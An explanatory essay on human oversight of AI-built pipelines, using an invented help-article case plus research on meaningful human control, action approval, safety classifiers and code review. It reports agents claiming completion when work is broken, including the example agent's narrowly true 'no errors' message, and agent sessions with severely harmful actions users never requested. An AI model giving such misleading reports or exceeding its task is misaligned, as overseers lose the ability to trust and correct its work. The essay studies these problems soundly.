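# How much must a human understand to oversee an AI-generated pipeline for text or code?

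## What is a generated pipeline, and where does the human stand in it?

A pipeline is a series of steps that takes in documents, data or code and puts out a changed version. Payroll offices use pipelines to turn timesheets into payslips, and publishers use them to turn manuscripts into web pages and e-books. Traditionally a programmer wrote the steps, so at least one person had to work out how each should behave. In a generated pipeline, an AI system writes or chooses the steps. The operator asks for the pipeline, runs it and decides whether to use the result. The reviewer, who is often also the operator, checks the program, its actions or its output before use.

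A code step is an ordinary program. It might change the year in the footer of every page of a website, and the same input will normally give the same output. In a model step, a language model (a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) reads the material and rewrites it. Making a letter friendlier requires a model step because nobody can write down an exact rule for friendliness. Two runs on the same letter can produce different results.

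The AI system that builds and runs the pipeline is usually an agent, meaning it carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model in a loop. The model calls a tool, the tool reads a file or runs a command and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping condition. To put 300 invoices into one spreadsheet, an agent might list the folder, open a few invoices, write a short program that extracts the amounts, run it, get an error, correct the program and run it again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way.

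This has become ordinary among software developers. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported lower daily use in April, at 37% (40% among developers), up from 14% in 2025. The two surveys differ too much to establish the exact level, but use is clearly rising.

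For office work, the evidence comes mostly from the companies that sell the agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's data and found that weekly users of Codex multiplied more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Growth was fastest among people who do not develop software, whose tasks include writing and editing documents. Still, among people who used either Codex or OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in the latest four weeks of the data, only 17.3% of those on organizational accounts and under 1% of those on personal accounts had used Codex. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorted 1.2 million sessions with the company's agent for office workers and put 16.4% of them under content creation and copywriting and 4.1% under document processing. Neither study counts pipelines specifically.

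### The vocabulary of checking

Programmers have long had to check each other's work, and four of their terms come up constantly once an agent does the writing.

A specification is a statement of what a program or transformation should do, which somebody can check it against. "Every customer gets one invoice a month, and its total equals the sum of its lines" is a minimal specification. A test is a small program that checks one such statement on a particular case. For example, a test might feed in a customer with orders of 10, 20 and 30 and fail unless the invoice comes to 60.

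A diff displays exactly what differs between two versions of a file. By convention a minus sign marks a line that has gone and a plus sign a line that is new:

```
- Open the Fernlink app and choose Settings.
+ Open the Fernhub app and choose Settings.
```

A pull request is a set of code changes that its author submits for review before they are merged into the main version. For example, a developer who corrects the tax rate in a web shop opens a pull request, and a colleague reads the changed lines, checks whether the tests pass, and accepts the change or sends it back. Articles and manuals stored as plain text files can go through the same procedure, though many editors have never seen it.

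### An invented example: 1,200 help articles

The following case is invented. An editor at a firm that makes home routers looks after 1,200 help articles, each in its own text file. She knows the articles well and cannot program. The firm has renamed its router from Fernlink to Fernhub, and every article still carries an old notice about a service that closed years ago. She asks an agent to remove the old notice at the bottom of each article, rewrite the articles in plainer language, change the product name throughout and save the files. The agent writes and runs this pipeline:

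1. A code step strips the old notice.
2. A model step rewrites the article in plainer language.
3. A code step replaces "Fernlink" with "Fernhub".
4. The program saves the new version in a folder next to the originals.

The agent's closing message reads: all 1,200 articles updated, no errors.

The pipeline has made two errors. The first is in the stripping step, which removes the notice with the line `text = text.split("Notice:")[0]`. This line keeps only the text before the word "Notice:", which begins every notice. That works when the notice ends the article, as it nearly always does, but in 40 articles somebody had added a paragraph below the notice, often with the telephone number of the repair line, and the step deleted that paragraph too. The second error is in the model step, which changed "You should not switch the router off while the light is flashing" to "You should switch the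 router off while the light is flashing" in 6 articles.

Both errors are silent because they raise no warning and leave the output looking normal. The closing message is accurate in a narrow sense, since the program did process 1,200 files without crashing. But in a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 41% said they often saw real agents claim completion when parts were missing or broken. The invented faults are also realistic for documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found sparse but severe errors in simulated editing work.

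If the editor reruns the stripping step on the same files, the same 40 articles will lose the same 40 paragraphs, but if she reruns the model step, the "not" may survive in all 6 articles or disappear from 4 others. The more common fault is also the less harmful one. The lost paragraphs affect about 3% of the articles, and mostly leave a customer without a phone number. The lost "not" affects only half a percent, but customers who follow those articles will do exactly what the articles were meant to prevent.

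It also matters who made which decision. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write), and each prompt set off about ten actions on average. The percentages are uncertain because a model inferred them from transcripts, but the split is large. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes the same arrangement from the user's side, with people handing over both the task and considerable authority over how the agent carries it out. The editor chose to remove the notices, but she didn't choose the rule for where a notice ends because she didn't know there was one.

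### Four things the editor could inspect

Before she publishes, the editor could look at her own instruction, the program, the record of the agent's actions, or the output.

Rereading the instruction takes a minute. It doesn't reveal either fault, because both arose later, but it does show her what she left open. "The old notice at the bottom" is wrong for 40 of her files, and "plainer language" doesn't limit what may change. The instruction is also the closest thing she has to a standard. A fuller version, such as "remove the notice and nothing else, and make sure every warning still forbids what it forbade before", would be a specification that somebody could check the articles against.

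A single line of the program caused the lost paragraphs. A programmer who had never seen the articles would probably let it pass, since it works wherever the notice comes last. The editor knows that some articles continue below the notice, but she can't read the line. Finding this fault in the program takes both the ability to read code and knowledge of the articles, whether one person has both or two people talk to each other. Reading the program doesn't help anyone explain the lost "not". For that step, the program contains only a request to the model along the lines of "rewrite this article in plainer language and keep all the facts", and the same request left the warnings intact in the other 1,194 articles.

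The record of the agent's actions lists the files it opened, the commands it ran and the places it saved to. The editor might learn from it that the agent opened only five articles before writing the program, and that all five had the notice at the very end. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify the 40 damaged files. The 6 bad rewrites don't stand out in the record either, because each appears as one call to the model and one saved file, like all the others. The record is more useful for detecting harm that doesn't show in the output. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the resulting code. If the agent had emptied a folder of unpublished drafts, the 1,200 articles would look the same, but the record would list the command.

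Only the output contains both faults, and they are fairly hard to notice there, because an article missing its last paragraph just ends a little sooner and a warning missing its "not" is still a fluent sentence. To see either fault, the editor has to compare the new article with the old one or remember what the old one contained. A diff doesn't help her much, because the model step has reworded almost every line. For each article, it shows almost all the old lines as removed and almost all the new lines as added, with the missing paragraph somewhere among the removed lines.

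She could also read a random sample of 20 articles. There is about an even chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 shortened articles, and about one chance in ten that it includes any of the 6 with a reversed warning. Even if it does include a damaged article, she may not notice the damage.

| What she inspects | The 40 lost paragraphs | The 6 lost "nots" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Not visible; shows a loose description of where the notice sits | Not visible; shows that she set no limit on rewording |
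| Program | Cause visible to someone who reads code and knows the articles | Not visible |
| Agent's actions | At most a hint, from how few articles the agent opened | Not visible |
| Output | Visible by comparison with the originals | Visible by comparison with the originals |

### Three moments of oversight

People often describe an arrangement like the editor's as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop or correct, what an automated system does. The phrase covers both someone who clicks "yes" on a command she does not understand and someone who reads all 1,200 articles against the originals. It helps to ask whether the person steps in before the agent acts, while it runs, or after it has finished.

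A person can approve an agent's work beforehand broadly, by reviewing a plan before the agent starts, or narrowly, through action approval, where the agent pauses before a single act, such as running a command, and the person allows or refuses it. If the plan had included "delete everything from the word 'Notice:' to the end of the file", the editor could have objected without knowing how to program, as long as she remembered the repair-line numbers. A prompt that asks whether the agent may run `update_articles.py` gives her almost no basis for deciding. Neither a plan nor a prompt could have shown her the lost "not", because the model had not yet written the sentence.

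Automated systems are also taking over the approval of actions from humans. Since August 14, new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans have sent each action to an automated classifier instead of the user, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This may well be a sensible tradeoff for dangerous commands, but it has little bearing on the help articles, because the editor asked for edited copies to be saved in her own folder.

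Watching during the run means following what the agent does and interrupting when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as Wu and colleagues summarize it, found that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that some of them stop approving each action beforehand and instead step in during the run. But one of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) thought that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one.

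A variant that takes less effort is to stop the pipeline at a chosen point. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier work in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can spread through every later step and force a restart. For the help articles, the obvious place to stop is between the stripping and rewriting steps. A diff at that point would show only the deletions, one paragraph from most articles and two from 40 of them. Even someone who can't program could easily see this, whereas in the final diff it is hard to spot among the rewrites. But the pipeline saves only its final versions, so this comparison is possible only if the editor asks for the stop in advance.

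Most people mean review afterwards when they talk about checking, and in software it happens at the pull request. Wu and colleagues contrast it with action approval. A reviewer examines something that already exists and can come back to it, while someone approving an action has to predict, often mid-task, the effects of something that has not happened yet. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who were careful at one of these were not reliably careful at the other. Of the three moments, only review afterwards allows a complete search for the lost "not", and only if the editor still has the original articles to compare.

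## How much must a person understand to be in control?

The editor with the 1,200 help articles can stop the run, reject the result and go back to the old files, so she counts as a human in the loop. But it would be odd to say she controlled what happened to the 40 lost paragraphs. Philosophers had already met this problem in the debate over weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Governments and campaigners wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

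They propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing. They reject mere presence as a test because someone whose job is to push a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or the options to affect anything that matters.

Tracking requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so that its behavior would change if the facts or the reasons changed in a way that mattered. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The stripping step has the same defect, because it responds to the word "Notice:" and not to where the notice ends.

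Whether the model step is under human control depends on how reliable it must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work by probability, provided they respond to the relevant features reliably enough for the purpose. Leaving 6 articles a little stiff in tone would be acceptable, but reversing 6 warnings is probably too many.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The help articles have a similar gap. The model's developers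 know that models sometimes drop a "not", but they have never heard of the Fernhub router. The editor, who knows that customers will blame her firm, has no idea how often a model reverses a sentence.

### The person who oversees

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the overseer instead of the system. They treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and argue that a person does this effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The editor meets some of these conditions much better than others.

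She has causal power, meaning she can make a relevant difference. She can hold back publication, and the originals are still in the next folder. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A "reject" button would have been a pseudo-option if the agent had overwritten the only copies before showing it to her. Having a real choice may also affect how much people feel they know. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one.

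She lacks epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of her decision situation. This covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, and some of it can be about the subject matter, which she knows better than any programmer. But she doesn't know that the program deletes text below the notice, so she decides whether to publish without knowing there is a risk.

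Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive to the task. At three minutes an article, comparing all 1,200 with the originals would take 60 hours. Sterz and colleagues regard oversight as ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. To have fitting intentions, she must want to catch the faults. She presumably does, but she also wants the renaming finished, and Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the overseer is also using the system for their own work.

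According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An editor who never looked can still be responsible, even if she lacked the knowledge these conditions require, because responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice. This is called tracing. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, the editor couldn't see the lost paragraphs in the final diff, but she could have asked the agent earlier to pause after the stripping step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible without undue difficulty.

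Neither account settles how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately chose the vague word "sufficient" because different settings require different levels of knowledge, and they leave the amount an open question.

### Three kinds of transparency

"Understanding the pipeline" can also mean several things. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that scientists may have of complex software:

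- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns input into output.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on its actual data and hardware. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, for example, and nobody will find that fault by studying the algorithm or the code.

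Creel argues that a person can have any of the three without the others, and that one may be enough for a given goal.

For the stripping step, functional transparency would be enough for the editor, since reading the rule in plain English would alert her to the problem even if she knew nothing about the code. Run transparency would also work, for example as a list of the text the program removed from each file.

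The model step is much less transparent. The model's rules for rewriting a sentence are implicit in a huge set of learned numbers. Creel points out that someone could in principle trace the response of every unit in a neural network and still not know why it gave its answer. The editor can have run transparency, which here mostly means seeing the old and new articles side by side.

Creel writes only about skilled users and sets aside people, like the editor, who receive information they can't interpret. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity can refer either to a property of a system or to the situation of the person facing it. The line that deletes the paragraphs is opaque to the editor in the second sense, even though it is about as transparent as code can be.

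### What a person has to be able to do

The editor understands some things and not others, so it helps to divide understanding into abilities and ask which act of control each one supports.

| Ability | Act of control that needs it | Can the editor do it? |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Writing the instruction and setting the standard for the result | Yes, though her wording left gaps |
| Predict the output for a new input | Approving a plan before it runs | Stripping: yes, once someone tells her the rule. Rewriting: nobody can in detail |
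| Recognize a failure | Accepting or rejecting the result | Yes, by comparing each article with the original |
| Stop or undo it | Limiting the damage | Yes, while the originals exist |
| Explain the mechanism | Finding the cause of a fault and the other cases it affects | Stripping: only with help. Rewriting: nobody can fully |
| Change it | Repairing the pipeline and keeping it in use | Only by asking the agent or a programmer |

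Some of these abilities are of little use on their own. The editor can restore all 1,200 articles in a minute without understanding anything about the pipeline, but she won't do it unless she recognizes that something has gone wrong.

Even if an editor only wants correct articles, an explanation of the mechanism can help her find other faults like the one she has found. Suppose a customer complains that one article no longer gives the repair line's number. If the editor learns why, she can search the originals for text below the notice and find all 40 affected articles. If a customer reports a reversed warning, even an expert can't offer her a similar search, so somebody has to compare every warning with its original.

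The editor also can't base her advance approval of the model step on a prediction of each result. At most, she might know from earlier trials roughly how often the model makes a serious mistake. She therefore has to rely much more on recognizing failures afterwards.

### Must somebody hold the theory of the program?

The computer scientist Peter Naur gave a demanding answer in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why each part is as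 it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

Naur held that documents can't fully convey this. In one of his cases, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. Group B was extending it and had the full program text, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A. Several times, group B proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

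Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved, even if it still ran and gave useful results. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A generated pipeline may never have been alive in this sense, because it can be built without any human having its theory.

Storey (2026), in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt to Cognitive Debt*, applied Naur's view to AI-written code. She describes a student team that by week seven or eight of a course could no longer make simple changes to its product without breaking something. Nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together, though the students blamed messy code. Storey calls this cognitive debt (also known as comprehension debt) and suggests that teams might require at least one human to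 fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about working with AI, had agents add whole features that he didn't review. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

The best argument for this position is that programs contain decisions about the world, and only someone who knows the relevant part of the world can make them. For example, where a notice ends determines whether customers can still find the phone number, even though it looks like a technical detail.

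Still, the evidence is a handful of cases. Naur complained that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but nobody had tested his own view that way either. His cases also concern large programs that people kept changing for years, whereas the editor's pipeline may run only once. If it goes wrong, she can throw it away and ask for another. Naur recommended something close to this for dead programs, because he thought starting afresh usually costs no more than reviving one. With an agent it costs very little, although no human will have a theory of the replacement either. The editor has much more reason to hold the theory if the firm plans to run the pipeline on every new article for the next five years. Even then, nobody can meet Naur's standard for the model step, since nobody can explain why the model produced one wording rather than another.

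### Is reliable behavior enough?

Scientists have long used results whose derivation they can't follow. A simulation may go through far more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. If people had to check every step, nobody would be justified in believing the result of any large simulation. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposes computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

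They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but an unreliable machine can also make a good cup by luck. If the editor opens three new articles and finds them fine, she doesn't yet know whether the pipeline is reliable.

The software company StrongDM acts on a similar idea when it ships code that no human has read. But Durán and Formanek want reasons, besides past success, to think the process is reliable. They name four sources of such reasons, which the editor could look for in her own case.

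Verification and validation are the strongest sources. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended model, and validation checks its results against the real world. For the help articles, that would mean checking the program against a precise instruction and the new articles against what the routers do. The editor has done neither. Robustness analysis compares models built in different ways to see whether they agree. Creel describes a related case in which cosmologists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors their field had not known about. The editor could ask a second agent to write the stripping step independently, then look at the files where the results differ, which might well expose the 40 articles. The pipeline is new, so she has no history of successful use. That leaves expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek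 consider a rather weak source by itself.

So the editor's pipeline isn't justified under computational reliabilism either. She doesn't have to read the program, but she does have to find out whether the process is reliable, and whether her way of finding out is reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes an algorithm whose openness seems to justify belief in its results, even though reliability indicators flag it as unreliable. Similarly, a programmer could read the stripping line, find it perfectly clear, and wrongly trust its results.

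A harder problem is that "most of the time" measures how often errors occur but not how serious they are. At least 96% of the new articles are free of both faults, but the editor can't tell from that figure that some of the rest instruct customers to do something they must not do. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) similarly argues that, for generative models in science, reliabilism is inadequate for rigorous work unless it includes information about the nature and source of a model's errors. The editor would need to know what kinds of errors the model makes, but not how it works. If she knew that models sometimes drop a negation, for example, she would know to check the warnings first.

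### Nobody reads the compiler's output either

Almost no programmer reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and few people think this leaves programmers out of control. Haldar (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, sees agents as continuing a trend in which each new layer of programming let programmers forget the details below it. Nobody could hold an app, the operating system and the physics of the processor in their head at once. Haldar concedes that agents aren't compilers yet, because people still have to catch their mistakes, but he thinks that for some kinds of app the description is already the real source and the code is disposable.

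People can trust compilers for reasons that mostly don't apply to requests in English. The most important is that a compiler's source language is defined. If a program adds 10, 20 and 30 and the compiled version gives 61, the compiler is wrong, and anyone can show it from the language's rules. If the editor asks an agent to remove "the old notice at the bottom" and it removes everything from the notice down, people could disagree about whether it misunderstood her. *Linguine* (2025) traces this tension between readable English and formal precision back to the 1960s and to Cobol, a business language whose English-like commands proved prone to ambiguity. Linguine is a programming language in a restricted form of English. Its users give up free phrasing so that its compiler can guarantee what it does with their sentences.

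Compiling the same source with the same compiler and settings also normally gives a program that does the same thing. But if the editor sends her request again tomorrow, the agent may write a different stripping step, perhaps a correct one. Once a code step is finished, it is repeatable. It may be wrong every time, like the stripping step, but a check of its output on a given input still holds the next time it processes that input.

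Many people have also used the same compilers for a long time. When a compiler has a bug, many programmers may run into it, and one fix helps them all. The editor's pipeline has one user. Millions of people may use the model that wrote it, but no one else has run this program on these articles. Shared use doesn't guarantee correctness, as the cosmologists found. Creel also warns that a programmer can call one of Python's built-in integration functions and get a number from a different calculation than the one she expected, with no error message.

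*Djinnlang* (2026) shows what it might take for the comparison to hold for a language model. In this experimental language, the programmer writes only specifications, and the model supplies the code and the proofs. Every specification must be provably unambiguous, so the model has no freedom over what the program does, and nobody needs to read the code. This works at present, though at high cost. It might suit a rule such as "every invoice total equals the sum of its lines", but it is hard to see how anyone could specify "plainer language" unambiguously.

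Another weakness of the compiler argument is that programmers skip only the machine instructions. Somebody has traditionally written or read the source code, which determines what the program will do. The editor has read only her own request, which doesn't determine where a notice ends. So the argument justifies ignoring only the layers below a complete statement of what the program does. One English sentence could be that statement for the stripping step, but the model step would require the rewritten articles themselves.

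### Letting the need vary with the stakes

Willison says that for a lot of generated code, losing track of the details doesn't matter. If a feature fetches data from a database and outputs it in a standard format, he can try it out, make a good guess at how it works and glance over the code. But if the core of an application becomes a black box, he can no longer reason confidently about it or plan new features. Haldar says people should understand the right layer, at the right time, in enough detail for the decision they are making. *Don't blame me* says limited knowledge may be less critical when oversight is mainly there to improve performance than when it has to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes.

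This is the most plausible of the three positions, partly because it can use the other two. Someone should hold the theory of a payroll pipeline that a firm will adapt for years, while evidence of reliable behavior may be enough for a script that sorts holiday photographs. The position also takes account of limited attention, since an editor who tried to understand everything equally well would have less time for the warnings.

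But somebody has to know the stakes, which also takes understanding. The editor's job was risky because the files she was editing also contained safety warnings, which a model step could reword. She would probably have called the job low-risk, since it involved a product name, an outdated notice and some clumsy wording. Even for a job that looks trivial, an operator needs to know what each step can change, what must stay the same, and how to restore the old version. None of this requires reading code, although somebody who can read it may have to supply part of the answer.

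The editor could also limit the harm the model can do instead of learning more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't safely deal with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, she could have a code step remove every warning before the model processes the article and put it back unchanged afterwards. She would then need to know much less about how models fail, but she would have to know what a warning looks like in all 1,200 articles.

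## Do people catch the errors when they review?

Every way of staying in control depends at some point on a person noticing that something is wrong. The editor's knowledge of her articles won't help a customer if she reads a warning whose meaning has been reversed and approves it anyway. The most direct test of whether people notice errors is a test of action approval, where a person allows or refuses one command at a time.

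### Dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only 6 that testers had blocked.

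The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ignorance may explain part of the low starting rate, but it can't easily explain the drop, since someone who can recognize a dangerous command at the fifth prompt can presumably still recognize it at the sixtieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted prompt appeared. If it didn't, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

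Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The comparison may also make the classifier look better than it is. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than people do at work, and the planted commands were the kind the classifier is designed to block. A command can be safe for the computer but still wrong for the job, like the editor's stripping step.

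So the testers' 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands isn't a general rate at which people find faults in generated work. But even at three times that rate, people at work would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

In real use, Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe, and someone who read every prompt closely might approve about as many. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something different, so it doesn't count as catching an error, but it does show that users don't approve everything the agent proposes. They may review plans more closely because a plan describes the job in terms they know, while permission prompts can arrive dozens of times a day and interrupt other work.

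According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

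### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Programmers might do better with code, which they can read at their own pace. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how they review generated code and approve actions, so the results are self-reported. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

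Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving an action without close review can be sensible if the action is familiar and low-risk. But the developers they surveyed don't seem to have reserved close review for risky actions. Those who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first.

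Only 2% of the developers said that reviewing generated code was generally not challenging. About half (51%) said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

One group did report closer checking. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

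- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or other protected data
- changing production or deployment settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

General carefulness may not explain this, because overall care in code review had no significant association with any of the seven types of action. The diff itself may matter. Wu and colleagues suggest that it gives people something concrete to check. For the editor, the equivalent would be a prompt that showed her the text about to disappear instead of the name of a program.

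### Where reviewers look

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four short Python files. Eye tracking can show whether people who say they are being careful actually read differently, which surveys can't. The researchers labelled certain passages as AI-generated, although the code came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT. They also added some faults. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in reading had to come from the label.

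People looked longer at labeled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines, but made no meaningful difference for very short passages. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of more detailed reading, so they conclude that people spent more time without being more thorough, though many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly.

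The extra time may still have been useful. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. The researchers didn't count how many of the planted faults their own participants found, so the experiment shows where participants directed their attention but not whether it helped them find the faults.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three other experiments that did look at what reviewers decided or repaired. Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers correct and incorrect proposed code revisions, varying the code's complexity and whether the revisions were labeled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on acceptance, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an older study with 37 students, Huang and colleagues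 found that reviewers accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. Tang and colleagues, with only 28 students, found that telling people a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of performance.

Telling reviewers that a machine wrote something therefore seems to make them slower and perhaps a little more suspicious. The editor already knows that an agent produced her articles, so she already has any benefit that comes from knowing. Singh's result suggests that she would gain more from having less to untangle at once.

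### Repairing a fault that a test has found

People do much better once they have been told there is a fault. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in ordinary language, a model wrote a program, and the platform ran the program against hidden tests. Whenever the program was correct, the platform tried to replace it with a version with a small planted fault. For example, a program that was supposed to count the negative numbers in a list added 2 to the count for each, instead of 1. The students could edit the code or send the model another request.

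Over 2,636 sessions, students dealt well with the planted faults. When the first reply in a session contained a planted fault, the student's next step led to a correct program 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for faults that had arisen naturally. (If the student sent another request, this counts the model's new program before any tampering.) Among students who edited the code themselves, the rates were 92.2% and 63.3%. The median edit changed 4 characters for planted faults and 24 for natural ones.

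These figures don't show that students can spot nine in ten faults by reading, because their instructor had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and failed tests confirmed that it had. The two kinds of fault also arose in different circumstances. A planted fault appeared only after the student's request had produced a correct program, whereas a natural one often meant that the student had misdescribed the task.

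The study does show, however, that even beginners can usually fix a small slip in an otherwise correct program when a failing test shows them the case. The stripping step contains a slip of this sort, which a programmer could correct in a minute. But the editor has no failing test, only the message "no errors".

### What happens to pull requests

Experienced reviewers say they hold AI-written pull requests to a higher standard than human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. More than three quarters of the respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI.

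| Rahman and colleagues: share of reviewers who said they… | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| start with low or very low trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| stop and ask for more information if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

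*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of how willing reviewers were to accept a revision without further explanation once it had passed the project's automated checks. For every type of change, respondents who were less willing to accept the AI version outnumbered those who were more willing. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, with 146 respondents less willing and 21 more willing. Years of reviewing experience made no detectable difference. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

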